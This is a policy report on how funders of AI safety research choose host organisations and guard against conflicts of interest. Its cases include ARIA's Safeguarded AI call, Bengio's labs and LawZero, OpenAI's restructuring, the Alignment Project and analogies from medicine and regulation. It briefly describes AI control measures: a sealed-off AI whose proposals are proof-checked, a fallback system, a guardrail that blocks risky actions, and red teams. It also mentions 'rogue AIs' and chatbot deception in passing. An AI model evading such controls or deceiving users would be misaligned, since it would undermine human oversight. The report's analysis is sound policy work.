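Bengio wanted several democracies to set up a network of laboratories to prepare defences against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not a person intended the harm. He expected regulation to reduce the danger but not remove it, because some countries would have weak laws and criminals would ignore the law anywhere. The laboratories would therefore build AI systems able to outmatch hostile ones, and would keep most of their methods secret. Governments would provide most of the money, but each laboratory would be a non-profit independent of every government, and its rules would forbid it to use AI for military or economic dominance.

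The proposal covered only part of safety research. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) advised a US government committee to fund open work on AI safety through academic laboratories and to keep the new network for classified work. The network's laboratories would run much like academic ones, but they would share results only with each other and have the money to pool expensive computing and attract the necessary staff. Citing Bengio in support of barring universities from an ordinary safety fund therefore stretches his argument.

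Bengio conceded that a company could probably raise money faster than a non-profit, and from several competing sources. But he argued that its investors would expect growing revenue and market share, so it would hide important discoveries from rivals. This secrecy would slow everyone's work on defences and leave the world exposed if the one company with a crucial discovery misused it or lost control of it.

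He added that commercial pressure affects which systems a company builds. An AI that cannot act on its own is safer, but it has far fewer commercial uses. For a research funder, this is his most useful argument, because requiring companies to publish would not address the problem. A developer can report every result honestly and still never study the designs it has no hope of selling. A grant could pay a company to study one of those designs, but the company would have little reason to continue after the grant ended.

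He argued against relying on a single national body because governments might use powerful AI for military or economic advantage, or against their opponents at home. He therefore wanted democracies to negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such uses. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing and some of the money. If one country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar power. The laboratories could also try different approaches and build on each other's progress.

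The proposal has weaknesses. A laboratory that gets most of its income from governments is never fully independent of them, because they can decline to renew its grant. Sharing the cost among countries helps if no single country pays most of it, but the largest contributor would still have a lot of influence. Bengio also wanted the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies, which would presumably want to use what they learned.

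Secrecy is another problem. Publishing a defence may well help an attacker get round it, as Bengio argued, but if defences were kept secret, taxpayers and outside scientists could not tell whether they worked. Laboratories in the network could check each other, but all of them would have an interest in keeping the programme going. More laboratories would also give thieves more places to steal from.

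Cost may be the hardest objection to answer, because a laboratory whose AI has to outmatch the world's most capable systems is itself a frontier developer and has to spend as much as one.

### What ARIA wanted the host to do

ARIA's call borrowed some of the parts of this idea that one country could try alone. The call belonged to Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The host would run the programme's machine-learning work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

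To balance supply and demand on an electricity grid, for example, experts following the plan in the ARIA call of April 2025 would first use AI assistants to write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. A much more capable AI, sealed off from the outside world, would then propose a control system and a proof that, according to the model, the system would never let those things happen. Other software would check the proof, and a more cautious backup system would take over whenever the check failed. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the model of the grid, so the host also had to work on the modelling.

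To do this, the host would further train a copy of an existing frontier model in several ways. ARIA warned that the resulting abilities would carry "substantial misuse risks". The host would also decide whether to publish a paper, license the technology or release model weights, even to other teams in the programme. One of those teams was supposed to look for weaknesses in how the host made these decisions.

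ARIA was thus mainly concerned about who would control a dangerous technology. People usually worry instead that company hosts will play down bad news about their own products. This difference affects how well the call's rules would work elsewhere.

ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, which preceded the 2025 calls, said the agency strongly expected the organisation to have a board with the "key mission" of keeping its AI in the service of humanity. The 2025 calls were stricter, requiring such a board and making this its "sole mission". ARIA relaxed its position on intellectual property, however. It had first expected the host to protect most inventions as trade secrets, but by June 2025 it had no fixed requirement and asked applicants to propose their own arrangements.

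### The planning grants

ARIA began in April 2025 with a competition for planning grants totalling £1m for up to five teams. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people and three and a half months to write a full proposal, including a constitution for the organisation. The first application was four pages. ARIA was also willing to pay for legal and accounting advice on setting up the organisation, an expense its normal rules might not allow.

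These grants were sensible because new non-profits in every competition lack the in-house lawyers that a company or university can ask to draft a constitution. Teams could also meet Bengio and the programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, at least twice. ARIA kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plan with the others, so that a good idea would not be lost if the team that proposed it did not win.

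By June, ARIA had funded what it called "a handful of teams". The June call does not name them, so it doesn't show whether any AI company or university was preparing to set up a non-profit. Anyone could enter the main competition without a planning grant, so teams that had won one had a head start but no guaranteed place.

### The exclusions and ARIA's reason for them

ARIA's main call, which opened on 25 June 2025, made "for-profit companies" and "universities directly hosting" the work ineligible. A footnote explained that ARIA did not expect such applicants to meet its standards for governance and security.

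This was a prediction about whole classes of organisation, and ARIA published no evidence for it. The prediction was reasonable about governance, because neither a company nor a university could easily have the sole mission that ARIA wanted. A company's directors have to consider its commercial success, and a university's governing body oversees teaching, buildings and pensions as well as research. ARIA did not make this argument explicitly, but its description of the board suggests it.

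The prediction was much weaker on security. A frontier developer already has to protect valuable model weights, and may do so better than any charity could in its first year. A university could use a separate, secure facility. ARIA asked applicants for security plans anyway, so it could have judged each plan on its merits.

The two exclusions were also partly redundant. If every host needs a board devoted to a single public mission, an ordinary company or university is already ineligible. Stating the exclusions still spared ineligible applicants from writing up to 50 pages. But it also removed ARIA's discretion, so a developer with an unusually good plan for a protected internal unit would have failed the first check before any expert read the plan.

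ARIA did not apply the rule to the rest of the programme. It listed 22 projects in the programme's theory strand, which develops mathematical languages for describing the world and proving things about it. University researchers led 16. The other leads included a company, Hashberg Ltd, non-profits such as Topos Research UK, and two independent researchers. These teams held little worth stealing, so it made sense to be stricter only with the host that would hold a powerful model.

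### The board, the outside money and the legal form

ARIA required a "diverse board" but left most of its design to applicants. They had to explain the board's powers, how it would choose and replace its members, and what would motivate those members to do their job. Asking them was more honest than setting a detailed rule, because ARIA had admitted in April that it did not know what the best governance structure was. On security, ARIA pointed applicants to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights.

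Applicants also had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6m (20% of the grant) if ARIA made the award. This money would cover non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA also asked for a long-term plan for the organisation to become independent of ARIA, whose grant would end after two years.

This requirement worked against the new founders ARIA hoped to attract. Teams that read the April call had six months to find £3.6m, and those that first saw the June call had 14 weeks. A large AI company could have promised the same sum to its own non-profit almost at once. ARIA accepted any source other than itself, so the money could come from a company that planned to use the results. A funder that wants independent hosts could require less promised funding from new organisations, or count only money from people and firms with no stake in the research.

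ARIA asked how applicants would make important features of the organisation, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable". It also asked how they would stop the organisation's inventions from moving elsewhere through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. These questions are better than only checking registration, because a non-profit can keep its legal status while its most valuable work moves to a company.

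The legal forms that ARIA suggested differ a lot in this respect:

| Legal form in England | Can it sign an agreement in its own name? | What protects its purpose and assets |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable incorporated organisation | Yes | Charity law; the regulator must approve a change of charitable purpose |
| Community interest company limited by guarantee | Yes | A legal "asset lock" limits where its assets can go; it cannot become an ordinary company |
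| Charitable trust | Usually not; the trustees sign | Charity law and the trust deed |
| Unincorporated association | No; members sign for it | Mainly its own rules, unless it is also a charity |

An unincorporated association would have been a strange choice for an £18m grant, because the people who signed for it could be personally liable for repaying it. A drafter who copies ARIA's list should leave this form out. Of the two forms at the top of the table, a charity suits an organisation that will be funded mainly by grants, and a community interest company suits one that expects to sell services.

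### The route through an affiliated non-profit

Companies and universities could still take part by setting up a separate British non-profit. ARIA said a leading AI company could do this, as could an established company that already worked in critical infrastructure. An academic institution could create a non-profit or help to create one, and ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples. The non-profit could share staff, money or a brand with its parent and sign licences with it, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures.

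The ties that ARIA allowed would have helped a new organisation start quickly. But each also gives the parent a way to influence it:

| Permitted tie | What the non-profit gains | How the parent could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers who already know the parent's models | They may hope to return to the parent, or may own its shares |
| Money | A quick way to find the £3.6m | The parent can hint that it will not pay again |
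| Brand | Easier recruitment and fundraising | Staff may avoid findings that would embarrass both organisations |
| Licences | A frontier model to work with | The parent can withdraw the model or seek special rights to the results |

Suppose a frontier developer creates a non-profit under its own brand, lends it 15 engineers, and gives it £3.6m and a copy of its best model. The developer then wants the non-profit to release a new tool early because a customer is waiting. A separate board offers real protection because it can refuse, and the developer cannot simply order the engineers to send over the code. But the refusal may not last if the developer appointed every board member and can replace them next year.

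ARIA's pass-or-fail eligibility rule guaranteed little except a separate legal entity, and a parent organisation could still choose that entity's whole board. The agency relied on its open questions to expose such arrangements, and reviewers would have compared the answers. A funder that copied the rule into a competition with hundreds of applicants, without requiring the 40 pages of answers on organisation, would lose most of the protection.

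ARIA also told AI companies that an affiliate could expand the market for their technology into several kinds of critical infrastructure. It was using the profit motive to attract parent companies while asking the non-profit to keep that motive out of its decisions. This compromise was defensible for Safeguarded AI because the host's task was to build a tool, and a parent that hoped to sell the tool would want it to work. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a project that tests whether the parent's own models are safe, because the parent would gain from a favourable result.

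This route suits universities better than companies. A university would rarely have a product to protect, so shared staff and a shared brand do less harm, and the new organisation gains a board that does not also have to run a campus. However, the new organisation must duplicate the payroll, accounts and insurance that the university already has. The expense is worthwhile for £18m, but it would take up too much of an ordinary grant of £450,000.

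### Why ARIA dropped the call

ARIA never chose a host. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the host was supposed to develop would soon be available anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began.

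Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could just stop. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the application deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The exclusions may have weakened the field of applicants, but there is no good evidence that they did. ARIA had warned in April that it might reject everyone if no team gave it enough confidence. Dalrymple, however, linked his prediction to the falling value of the work and did not criticise the applicants, which leaves open whether the exclusions weakened the field. There is also no evidence that the rule would have produced a well-governed host, because no organisation ever had to operate under it.

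But this model can be slow. At least nine months would have passed between the April call and the start of the research, and a new organisation would then have had to hire most of its staff. An existing company or university could have started sooner. A year of progress in this field can make a research plan obsolete, so a funder should create a new organisation only for work that will still matter when the organisation is ready.

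ARIA limited its own losses well by splitting the competition into two stages, so it had committed at most £1m to planning when it decided not to spend £18m. Applicants fared worse, since some had presumably spent months writing proposals and finding outside donors. A funder that expects rapid change should tell applicants that it may cancel if the technology moves on, as well as if their proposals fall short.

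The case for special security also weakened. ARIA later wrote on its programme page that another part of Safeguarded AI had assumed high-risk AI with both helpful and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that progress had disproved this. If anyone can already obtain a dangerous ability, a host gains much less by guarding its own version, so funders should set a date to review any bar based on security.

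### Independence by role in the 2026 call

ARIA used a very different rule when it returned to the subject. In May 2026 it offered £20m for software components with mathematical proofs that they are secure. It welcomed applications from start-ups, established industry and academia, and from teams that included non-profits. By November, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m each. In early December it was still inviting proposals from "academia, industry, and non-profits".

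The 2026 rule separates the people who build software from the people who test it. "Blue teams" write software and prove that it is secure, while a single "red team" tries to break it. ARIA allowed organisations to apply for both roles but would not award both to the same organisation. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for reviewing the results. The red team can watch the builders throughout, so it can learn how the software works before its week of attacks. ARIA pays the red team through a service contract and the blue teams through research grants.

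This rule deals with conflicts of interest more directly than a ban on companies does. A company may want its own software to look secure, but someone else tries to break in and writes the report. The builders must also publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can check them. A small, trusted program can verify a proof, so outsiders don't have to trust the company or AI that wrote it.

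Most safety research produces evidence that is harder to check. No short proof can show that a chatbot never deceives its users, and a team testing for deception has many opportunities to choose an easy test. Separating builders from testers would still help, but the funder would have to choose the testers more carefully. ARIA's wording bars "the same organisation or team" from both roles but does not mention parents and subsidiaries, so a company could in principle build while its affiliate tested. A drafter can close this gap by treating organisations under common control as one.

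The two calls had different purposes, so the second does not show that ARIA thought the first was a mistake. The 2025 host would have held a powerful model and decided who could use it, while the 2026 teams produce defensive software that ARIA wants widely adopted. Companies are well suited to this second kind of work because they can use their existing products and customers to get a secure component to the public.

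### Whether non-profit status lasts

LawZero is the closest existing example of what Bengio proposed. He launched the non-profit in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30m from philanthropic donors. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

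The design follows Bengio's observation that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. It also makes LawZero somewhat more likely to remain a non-profit, since it has less reason to become a company while its main product is hard to sell. That could change if guardrails proved valuable to AI developers.

LawZero's funding differs from Bengio's 2023 plan, in which governments would pay for most of the work. An average Alignment Project grant is only about 2% of what LawZero raised at its launch. Its early donors included two with ties to Anthropic: Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. A funder therefore should not treat non-profit status as proof that a host has no financial link to a developer, although these gifts do not give Anthropic control over LawZero.

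OpenAI shows what can happen when a non-profit needs far more money than donors will give. It began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that limited what investors could earn and stayed under the control of the non-profit's board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not have kept the laboratory running without its employees and Microsoft, its largest investor.

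In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. On 28 October 2025 it completed a compromise restructuring, which turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

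OpenAI's charity still exists, is very rich and formally controls the company. But OpenAI no longer limits investors' profits, and most of the financial gain from its success will go to people outside the charity. A public funder that supported the laboratory in 2016 because it was a non-profit could have found the research it funded inside one of the world's most valuable companies a decade later.

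The attorneys general made a difference because they had legal powers and did not depend on OpenAI for money. This is a good reason to prefer a legal form with an outside regulator over a promise in a grant application. In England, a charity's purposes and a community interest company's asset lock continue after a grant ends. A condition in a funding agreement normally ends with the agreement, which in ARIA's case would have lasted two years.

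A strong asset lock can stop a non-profit from giving its assets away, but it may not stop the organisation from selling them at a fair price, and it cannot make researchers stay. If the whole team resigns to start a company, the charity keeps its computers but loses most of its ability to use them. A funder worried about this can require the host to publish code and data as the work proceeds, where that is safe. For material too dangerous to publish, the agreement can name another non-profit or a government institute to receive a copy if the host closes or changes its purpose.

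## Testing a host for conflicts of interest

A host's legal form is a poor guide to its independence, so a funder that wants an independent host has to find out who pays it, who controls it and who can stop it from publishing.

### Personal and organisational conflicts

A researcher has a personal conflict of interest when a finding could help or harm their finances or career. If a professor owns shares in a start-up whose safety tool her team is testing, the university can ask a colleague without shares to run the analysis. An organisational conflict is harder to fix by changing researchers. When a developer hosts a study of its own model, any replacement for the lead researcher also works for the developer and probably owns its shares.

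An organisation can also have a conflict of interest when none of its staff do. Suppose a small institute would have to close if one AI developer stopped donating. Its researchers may own no shares in the developer and have no wish to work there, but their director still has a strong reason to steer them away from a study that would embarrass the developer.

Funders can require the host to disclose the conflict, so that reviewers and readers can allow for it. They can manage the conflict by changing how the study is run, for example by having an outsider choose the tests or analyse the data. Or they can exclude the host from the whole programme or only from studies in which it has a stake.

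Disclosure takes little effort, and a funder cannot manage or exclude a conflict it does not know about, but disclosure can do little by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers looked closely at a jar of coins and told other people how much money it held. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated, and did so more when the other person knew about the incentive. The listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough. Readers of a safety study that a developer paid for have the same difficulty, because they cannot work out from a funding statement how much to discount the findings.

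### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on sponsors comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review, published by the medical evidence network Cochrane, of whether studies of drugs and medical devices tend to favour the companies that sponsor them. The reviewers collected 75 papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the results where they could. They did not re-examine individual trials.

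| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

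A risk ratio of 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The harms figure is so uncertain that it is consistent with either a large bias or no bias.

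The reviewers also looked for weak methods that might explain the gap but found none. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checklists for bias do not detect the cause of the difference.

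Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can affect a study, such as framing the question, designing the comparison, analysing the data and wording the conclusion. An AI developer could, for example, compare its model only with a weak rival. Reviewers could easily approve such a study if they check only that the proposal's methods are sound, so they should also ask who chose the question and the comparison.

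This evidence has limits, even for medicine. No one can assign sponsors to studies at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. Some of the gap could therefore exist because companies chose more effective products to test, although the reviewers attribute it to bias.

The findings apply best to AI studies that resemble a drug trial, such as a test of whether a developer's safeguards work. They apply poorly to a mathematical proof about alignment, where there is no product to favour. The bias in AI testing could be larger or smaller than in medicine. AI evaluators have fewer shared standards than drug researchers, so a sponsor can more easily pick a test that favours its product. But an outsider can repeat a test on a downloadable model in days, while repeating a drug trial takes years.

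The review's most important limit for host rules is that it grouped studies that companies ran with studies they only paid for, so a university study with company money counted as industry-sponsored. The review therefore gives a funder no reason to think that moving a company-funded study to a university will remove the bias.

AI safety researchers do not seem to have made a similar comparison of results by sponsor. The nearest recent work is about which subjects companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once a product is in use, such as bias. It also found little research on harms in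 areas such as health care and finance. These findings suggest that a fund whose priorities follow the companies' interests could neglect the same subjects, though they are not evidence that the companies' results are wrong.

### Rules for researchers

The US Public Health Service, a group of health agencies that includes NIH, has unusually precise rules on personal conflicts. Under the version adopted in 2011, researchers must tell their host about certain financial interests related to their work. For a company listed on a stock exchange, they must report an interest if the past year's payments and the value of any shares total more than $5,000. For a private company, they must report payments above $5,000 and any shares at all. The interests of a spouse or dependent child also count.

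The host then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it must write a plan for managing the conflict and report it to the funding agency before spending any of the grant. The plan might require the researcher to sell the shares, bring in an independent monitor or leave part of the study to someone else.

These rules would work well for a university professor who advises an AI company, but badly for a company host. They don't require researchers to report their salary from the host or, if the host is a business, their shares in it. Suppose a developer hosts a study of its own model. An engineer there with $2m of its shares would not have to report them, but a lecturer on the same project who had earned $6,000 from the developer would have to report that income.

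The exemption makes sense for a rule about side interests, because the engineer's employer is already known. But the host also judges the conflicts, and it cannot sensibly judge its own. When the Department of Health and Human Services revised the rules, it considered covering institutions' conflicts but decided not to. A drafter who copies the $5,000 threshold therefore needs a separate rule for hosts' own conflicts.

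### Rules for organisations

US procurement law has such a rule. The long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in its subpart 9.5, tells contracting officers to identify organisational conflicts early and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before they award a contract. Lawyers usually sort these conflicts into three types:

| Type | Example in AI safety | Can an internal barrier fix it? |
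|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A testing company sees rivals' confidential results and then bids against them | Often, if it keeps the information from the bidding team |
| Biased ground rules | A developer helps write a safety standard that its own models must meet | Seldom, once it has influenced the standard |
| Impaired objectivity | A company evaluates a model that it or its parent sells | Usually not |

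The last row matters most for research hosts. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contract awards, has repeatedly found that an internal barrier does not remove impaired objectivity. The separate team still belongs to an organisation that gains from a good result. If a developer offers to put publicly funded research in a protected unit, that barrier might stop secrets from leaking to the product team, but it would not make the unit a neutral judge of the company's products.

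The regulation has no threshold in dollars or percentages. An officer who cannot resolve a conflict may refuse the award, but must first give the company the reasons and a chance to respond. A senior official can waive the rule if applying it would harm the government's interests. This flexibility helps when only one organisation can do a job, but applicants cannot predict the outcome from the text. The rule covers contracts, not grants, so it would not automatically apply to an American research fund. FFRDCs have a separate duty to be free of organisational conflicts.

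The EU's AI Act has a stricter test for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Panel members must be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. That standard suits people who may warn regulators about a company, but it would be too broad for a research host because the Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that release a model free of charge. A university that has put its own model on the market could fail the test even if it has never taken money from a company.

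The AI Office also buys safety work, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9m of technical assistance, including help evaluating models for biological and cyber risks. The EU's general financial rules allow officials to reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could harm its performance, but an earlier dispute showed that this wording is vague. The Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. BlackRock invested in companies that such rules could affect, and its bid was far below the maximum price. In 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for not examining the conflict more carefully, but found that the rules gave its officials too little guidance.

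A very low bid can be a warning sign. A company that offers to do a safety study for half the expected cost may be efficient, or it may value the influence that comes with hosting the study. Officials need to know in advance which facts make a conflict serious. If the rules only ban "conflicting interests" in general, officials have to decide this under pressure from a cheap and well-qualified bidder.

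### Hungary's barred universities

The EU applied a much stricter rule in Hungary, barring hosts because of how they were governed. Viktor Orbán's government had placed many universities and research bodies under public-interest trusts. According to Science|Business, the trusts' board members had strong links to the government, held their posts for life and made important decisions with little oversight. In December 2022 the EU stopped making new funding commitments to the trusts and the institutions they ran. This excluded 30 institutions, 21 of them universities, from the Horizon Europe research and Erasmus+ exchange programmes.

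Officials only had to check whether a trust ran the applicant, not prove that a trustee had interfered with a particular project. A safety funder could write a similar rule for non-profits whose boards a frontier developer can appoint, without waiting for evidence that the developer had suppressed a finding.

The rule was much harder on the people it affected, because neither a Hungarian physicist nor the physicist's university could dismiss a trustee. Only the government could change the law, and it had other reasons to quarrel with the EU. Science|Business interviewed Hungarian academics about how the ban harmed students and researchers with no role in politics. One academic, Kováts, still supported the ban because trustees could abuse their power, but thought the EU had probably also used it to pressure the government.

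Hungary amended its law in December 2024, but the Commission kept the ban. Officials objected that the changes did not apply to all the trusts, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian model-changed universities remain outside of the Erasmus and Horizon programmes* (2024). After Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán's in April 2026, Hungary and the Commission reached a wider deal on EU money, but it left out Horizon Europe because the Commission wanted Hungary to phase out the trusts first. Magyar promised to abolish them by the end of August, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn*.

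The Commission proposed ending the restrictions in September, after Hungary reported its reforms (The Brussels Times, *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, lifted the ban on 13 October 2026 (Mugur, *Consiliul UE ridică interdicția de finanțare pentru entități maghiare*, 2026). The ban had lasted almost four years.

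A funder can avoid much of this harm by letting each host solve its own problem. For example, a non-profit could regain eligibility by replacing the directors whom a developer appointed, without waiting for every other organisation of its type to do the same. This would require more checking than the EU's rule, but a fund with a few dozen affected applicants could manage it.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

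Rules for hosts do not remove a conflict of interest that begins with the funder. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, and Microsoft and Amazon are among their largest investors. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the fund. AWS offered up to £5m in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government's announcements gave no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft.

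AISI assigned experts, called "Research Sponsors", to particular proposals. They reviewed the initial applications and helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A panel that excluded these experts then assessed the full applications, and a Selection Board decided which to fund. Excluding them was sensible because they might have favoured the proposals they had worked on.

The protection against company influence is less clear. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but its answers to them did not define a conflict or explain what would happen if it found one. AISI also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. This is understandable, because a venture capital firm and a research council want different things, but on its face the permission also applied to the AI companies.

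OpenAI denies any such influence. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and that it paid for more projects from a pool that experts had already vetted. The timing supports this, since applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift the following February, so it did not set the questions that applicants answered. This argument does not cover Anthropic and AWS, which had backed the fund since its launch.

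The companies could affect the fund without choosing any projects. AISI may want their support again, so its officials could avoid awards that would annoy a donor, even if the donor never complained. In its account of the gift, OpenAI wrote that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. The division of labour this implies fairly reflects who has which resources, but it also suits OpenAI because it leaves much of the closest study of OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

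Possible conflicts can also involve non-profits. Bengio is on the fund's advisory board, and the fund gave a grant to his own non-profit, LawZero. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing projects, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision about LawZero. Other advisers also have ties to the field's main organisations. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, whom AISI lists as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A fund that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of the available expertise. If the fund published each adviser's interests and a record of who withdrew from which decisions, outsiders could see how it handled possible conflicts.

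Grant-holders' freedom to publish depends on who funds them. AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, and that projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. Applicants had to check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. DSIT's template agreement is fairly generous: the host owns its results and can spend grant money on publishing them. But the template covers only projects that DSIT funds, and other funders can set different terms.

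The template also has gaps. Its duty to report outside contributions does not cover a company's support for other work in the same laboratory, so a developer could pay for most of a research group without appearing in the project's accounts. DSIT may also suspend or reclaim a grant if one of the host's employees brings the department into disrepute. The department probably had fraud and scandals in mind when it included this clause, but a researcher whose results embarrass AISI might reasonably worry about it. A sentence exempting honest research findings would fix this.

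There is a good case for accepting company money anyway. The fund grew from £15m to £27m when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and many of the extra projects might otherwise have gone unfunded. It also seems fair for companies to help pay for research into the risks their products create. *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project amid questions over digital sovereignty*, the headline in Capacity, points to a different worry, that a British public programme may come to depend on American companies. For a fund that mostly supports theory, the benefits probably outweigh the risks. A fund that tests the donors' own products should refuse their money or put a much stronger barrier between donors and decisions.

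### The Health Effects Institute

American air pollution research has had such a barrier for more than 40 years. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, began studying the health effects of vehicle emissions in 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have traditionally shared its core costs equally. Each had reason to want research the other would accept, since the EPA sets emission limits and carmakers must meet them.

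HEI has an independent board, and a committee of outside scientists, rather than either sponsor, selects the studies and oversees the research. A different committee, which has no part in choosing projects, reviews the final reports. HEI then publishes each report with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the findings suit the sponsors.

The institute's best-known test came after Harvard researchers linked fine-particle pollution to early death in a study of six American cities. Industry groups challenged the findings and demanded the data, which included confidential health records. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. The original team had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 2000, HEI's team, funded partly by industry, reported 28%, confirming a result that much of industry disliked.

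The argument continued after the reanalysis. In 2018 the EPA proposed limiting its own use of studies whose underlying data were not public, which would have affected research like Harvard's. Although HEI could make the evidence more credible, it had no power to make a government act on it.

Joint funding works much less well when sponsors control the choice of projects. In 1988 American tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, which also had a board of scientific advisers. But company executives could approve some projects without the usual scientific review, and those projects tended to be more useful to the industry in disputes about second-hand smoke. The comparison suggests that a funder should worry more about whether industry can choose the projects than about whether it pays for them.

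The Alignment Project uses expert panels, as HEI does, but it lacks some of HEI's other protections. Half of HEI's money comes from a government sponsor that regulates the companies paying the other half. The Alignment Project's government sponsor, DSIT, wants people to adopt AI, and the government has promoted the project partly as a way to build trust in the technology and keep Britain competitive. A reassuring result could therefore please both the companies and the department. HEI's industry money also comes from many competing manufacturers, while OpenAI alone provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money.

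A small fund can copy the useful parts without creating a new institute. It can collect non-refundable contributions from companies before it announces its research topics, and keep donors' employees out of scoring. It can also promise to publish a list of funded projects and their results, so that a missing report is easy to notice.

### Five questions for a host

A funder can apply the same approach to hosts by asking first what product is under study, and then about the host's income, board seats, equity and right to publish. The product comes first because ties to a company matter much less when the research cannot affect that company. For example, a non-profit that gets half its income from OpenAI may have no serious conflict in studying hospital software that uses none of OpenAI's models.

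The funder can use the following table for each company with a stake in the study. The percentages are starting points, since no research has found the level of income at which bias begins.

| Question | Disclose | Manage | Exclude as host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose product is under study? | The findings are unlikely to affect the company | The findings concern a type of product that the company sells | The host, its parent or its subsidiary makes the product |
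| What share of the host's income comes from the company? | Under 5% | 5% to 20% | Over 20% |
| Who appoints the board? | The company appoints nobody, but a director used to work there | The company appoints a minority | The company can appoint or remove a majority |
| Who owns shares? | The host holds some through a diversified fund | The host or its senior researchers own shares directly | The company controls the host, or the host's finances depend on the company's share price |
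| Who can stop publication? | The company may comment on a draft | The company may delay publication briefly to remove specified secrets, and the host may disclose the cuts | The company can veto findings or hide that it removed something |

The funder should base its decision on the most serious conflict it finds. A host that gets little income from a company should still fail if that company can veto its findings. But the funder should let an applicant correct a problem before signing, because a bad publication clause may take only a week to renegotiate. The applicant would then have a remedy within its control, which the Hungarian universities did not.

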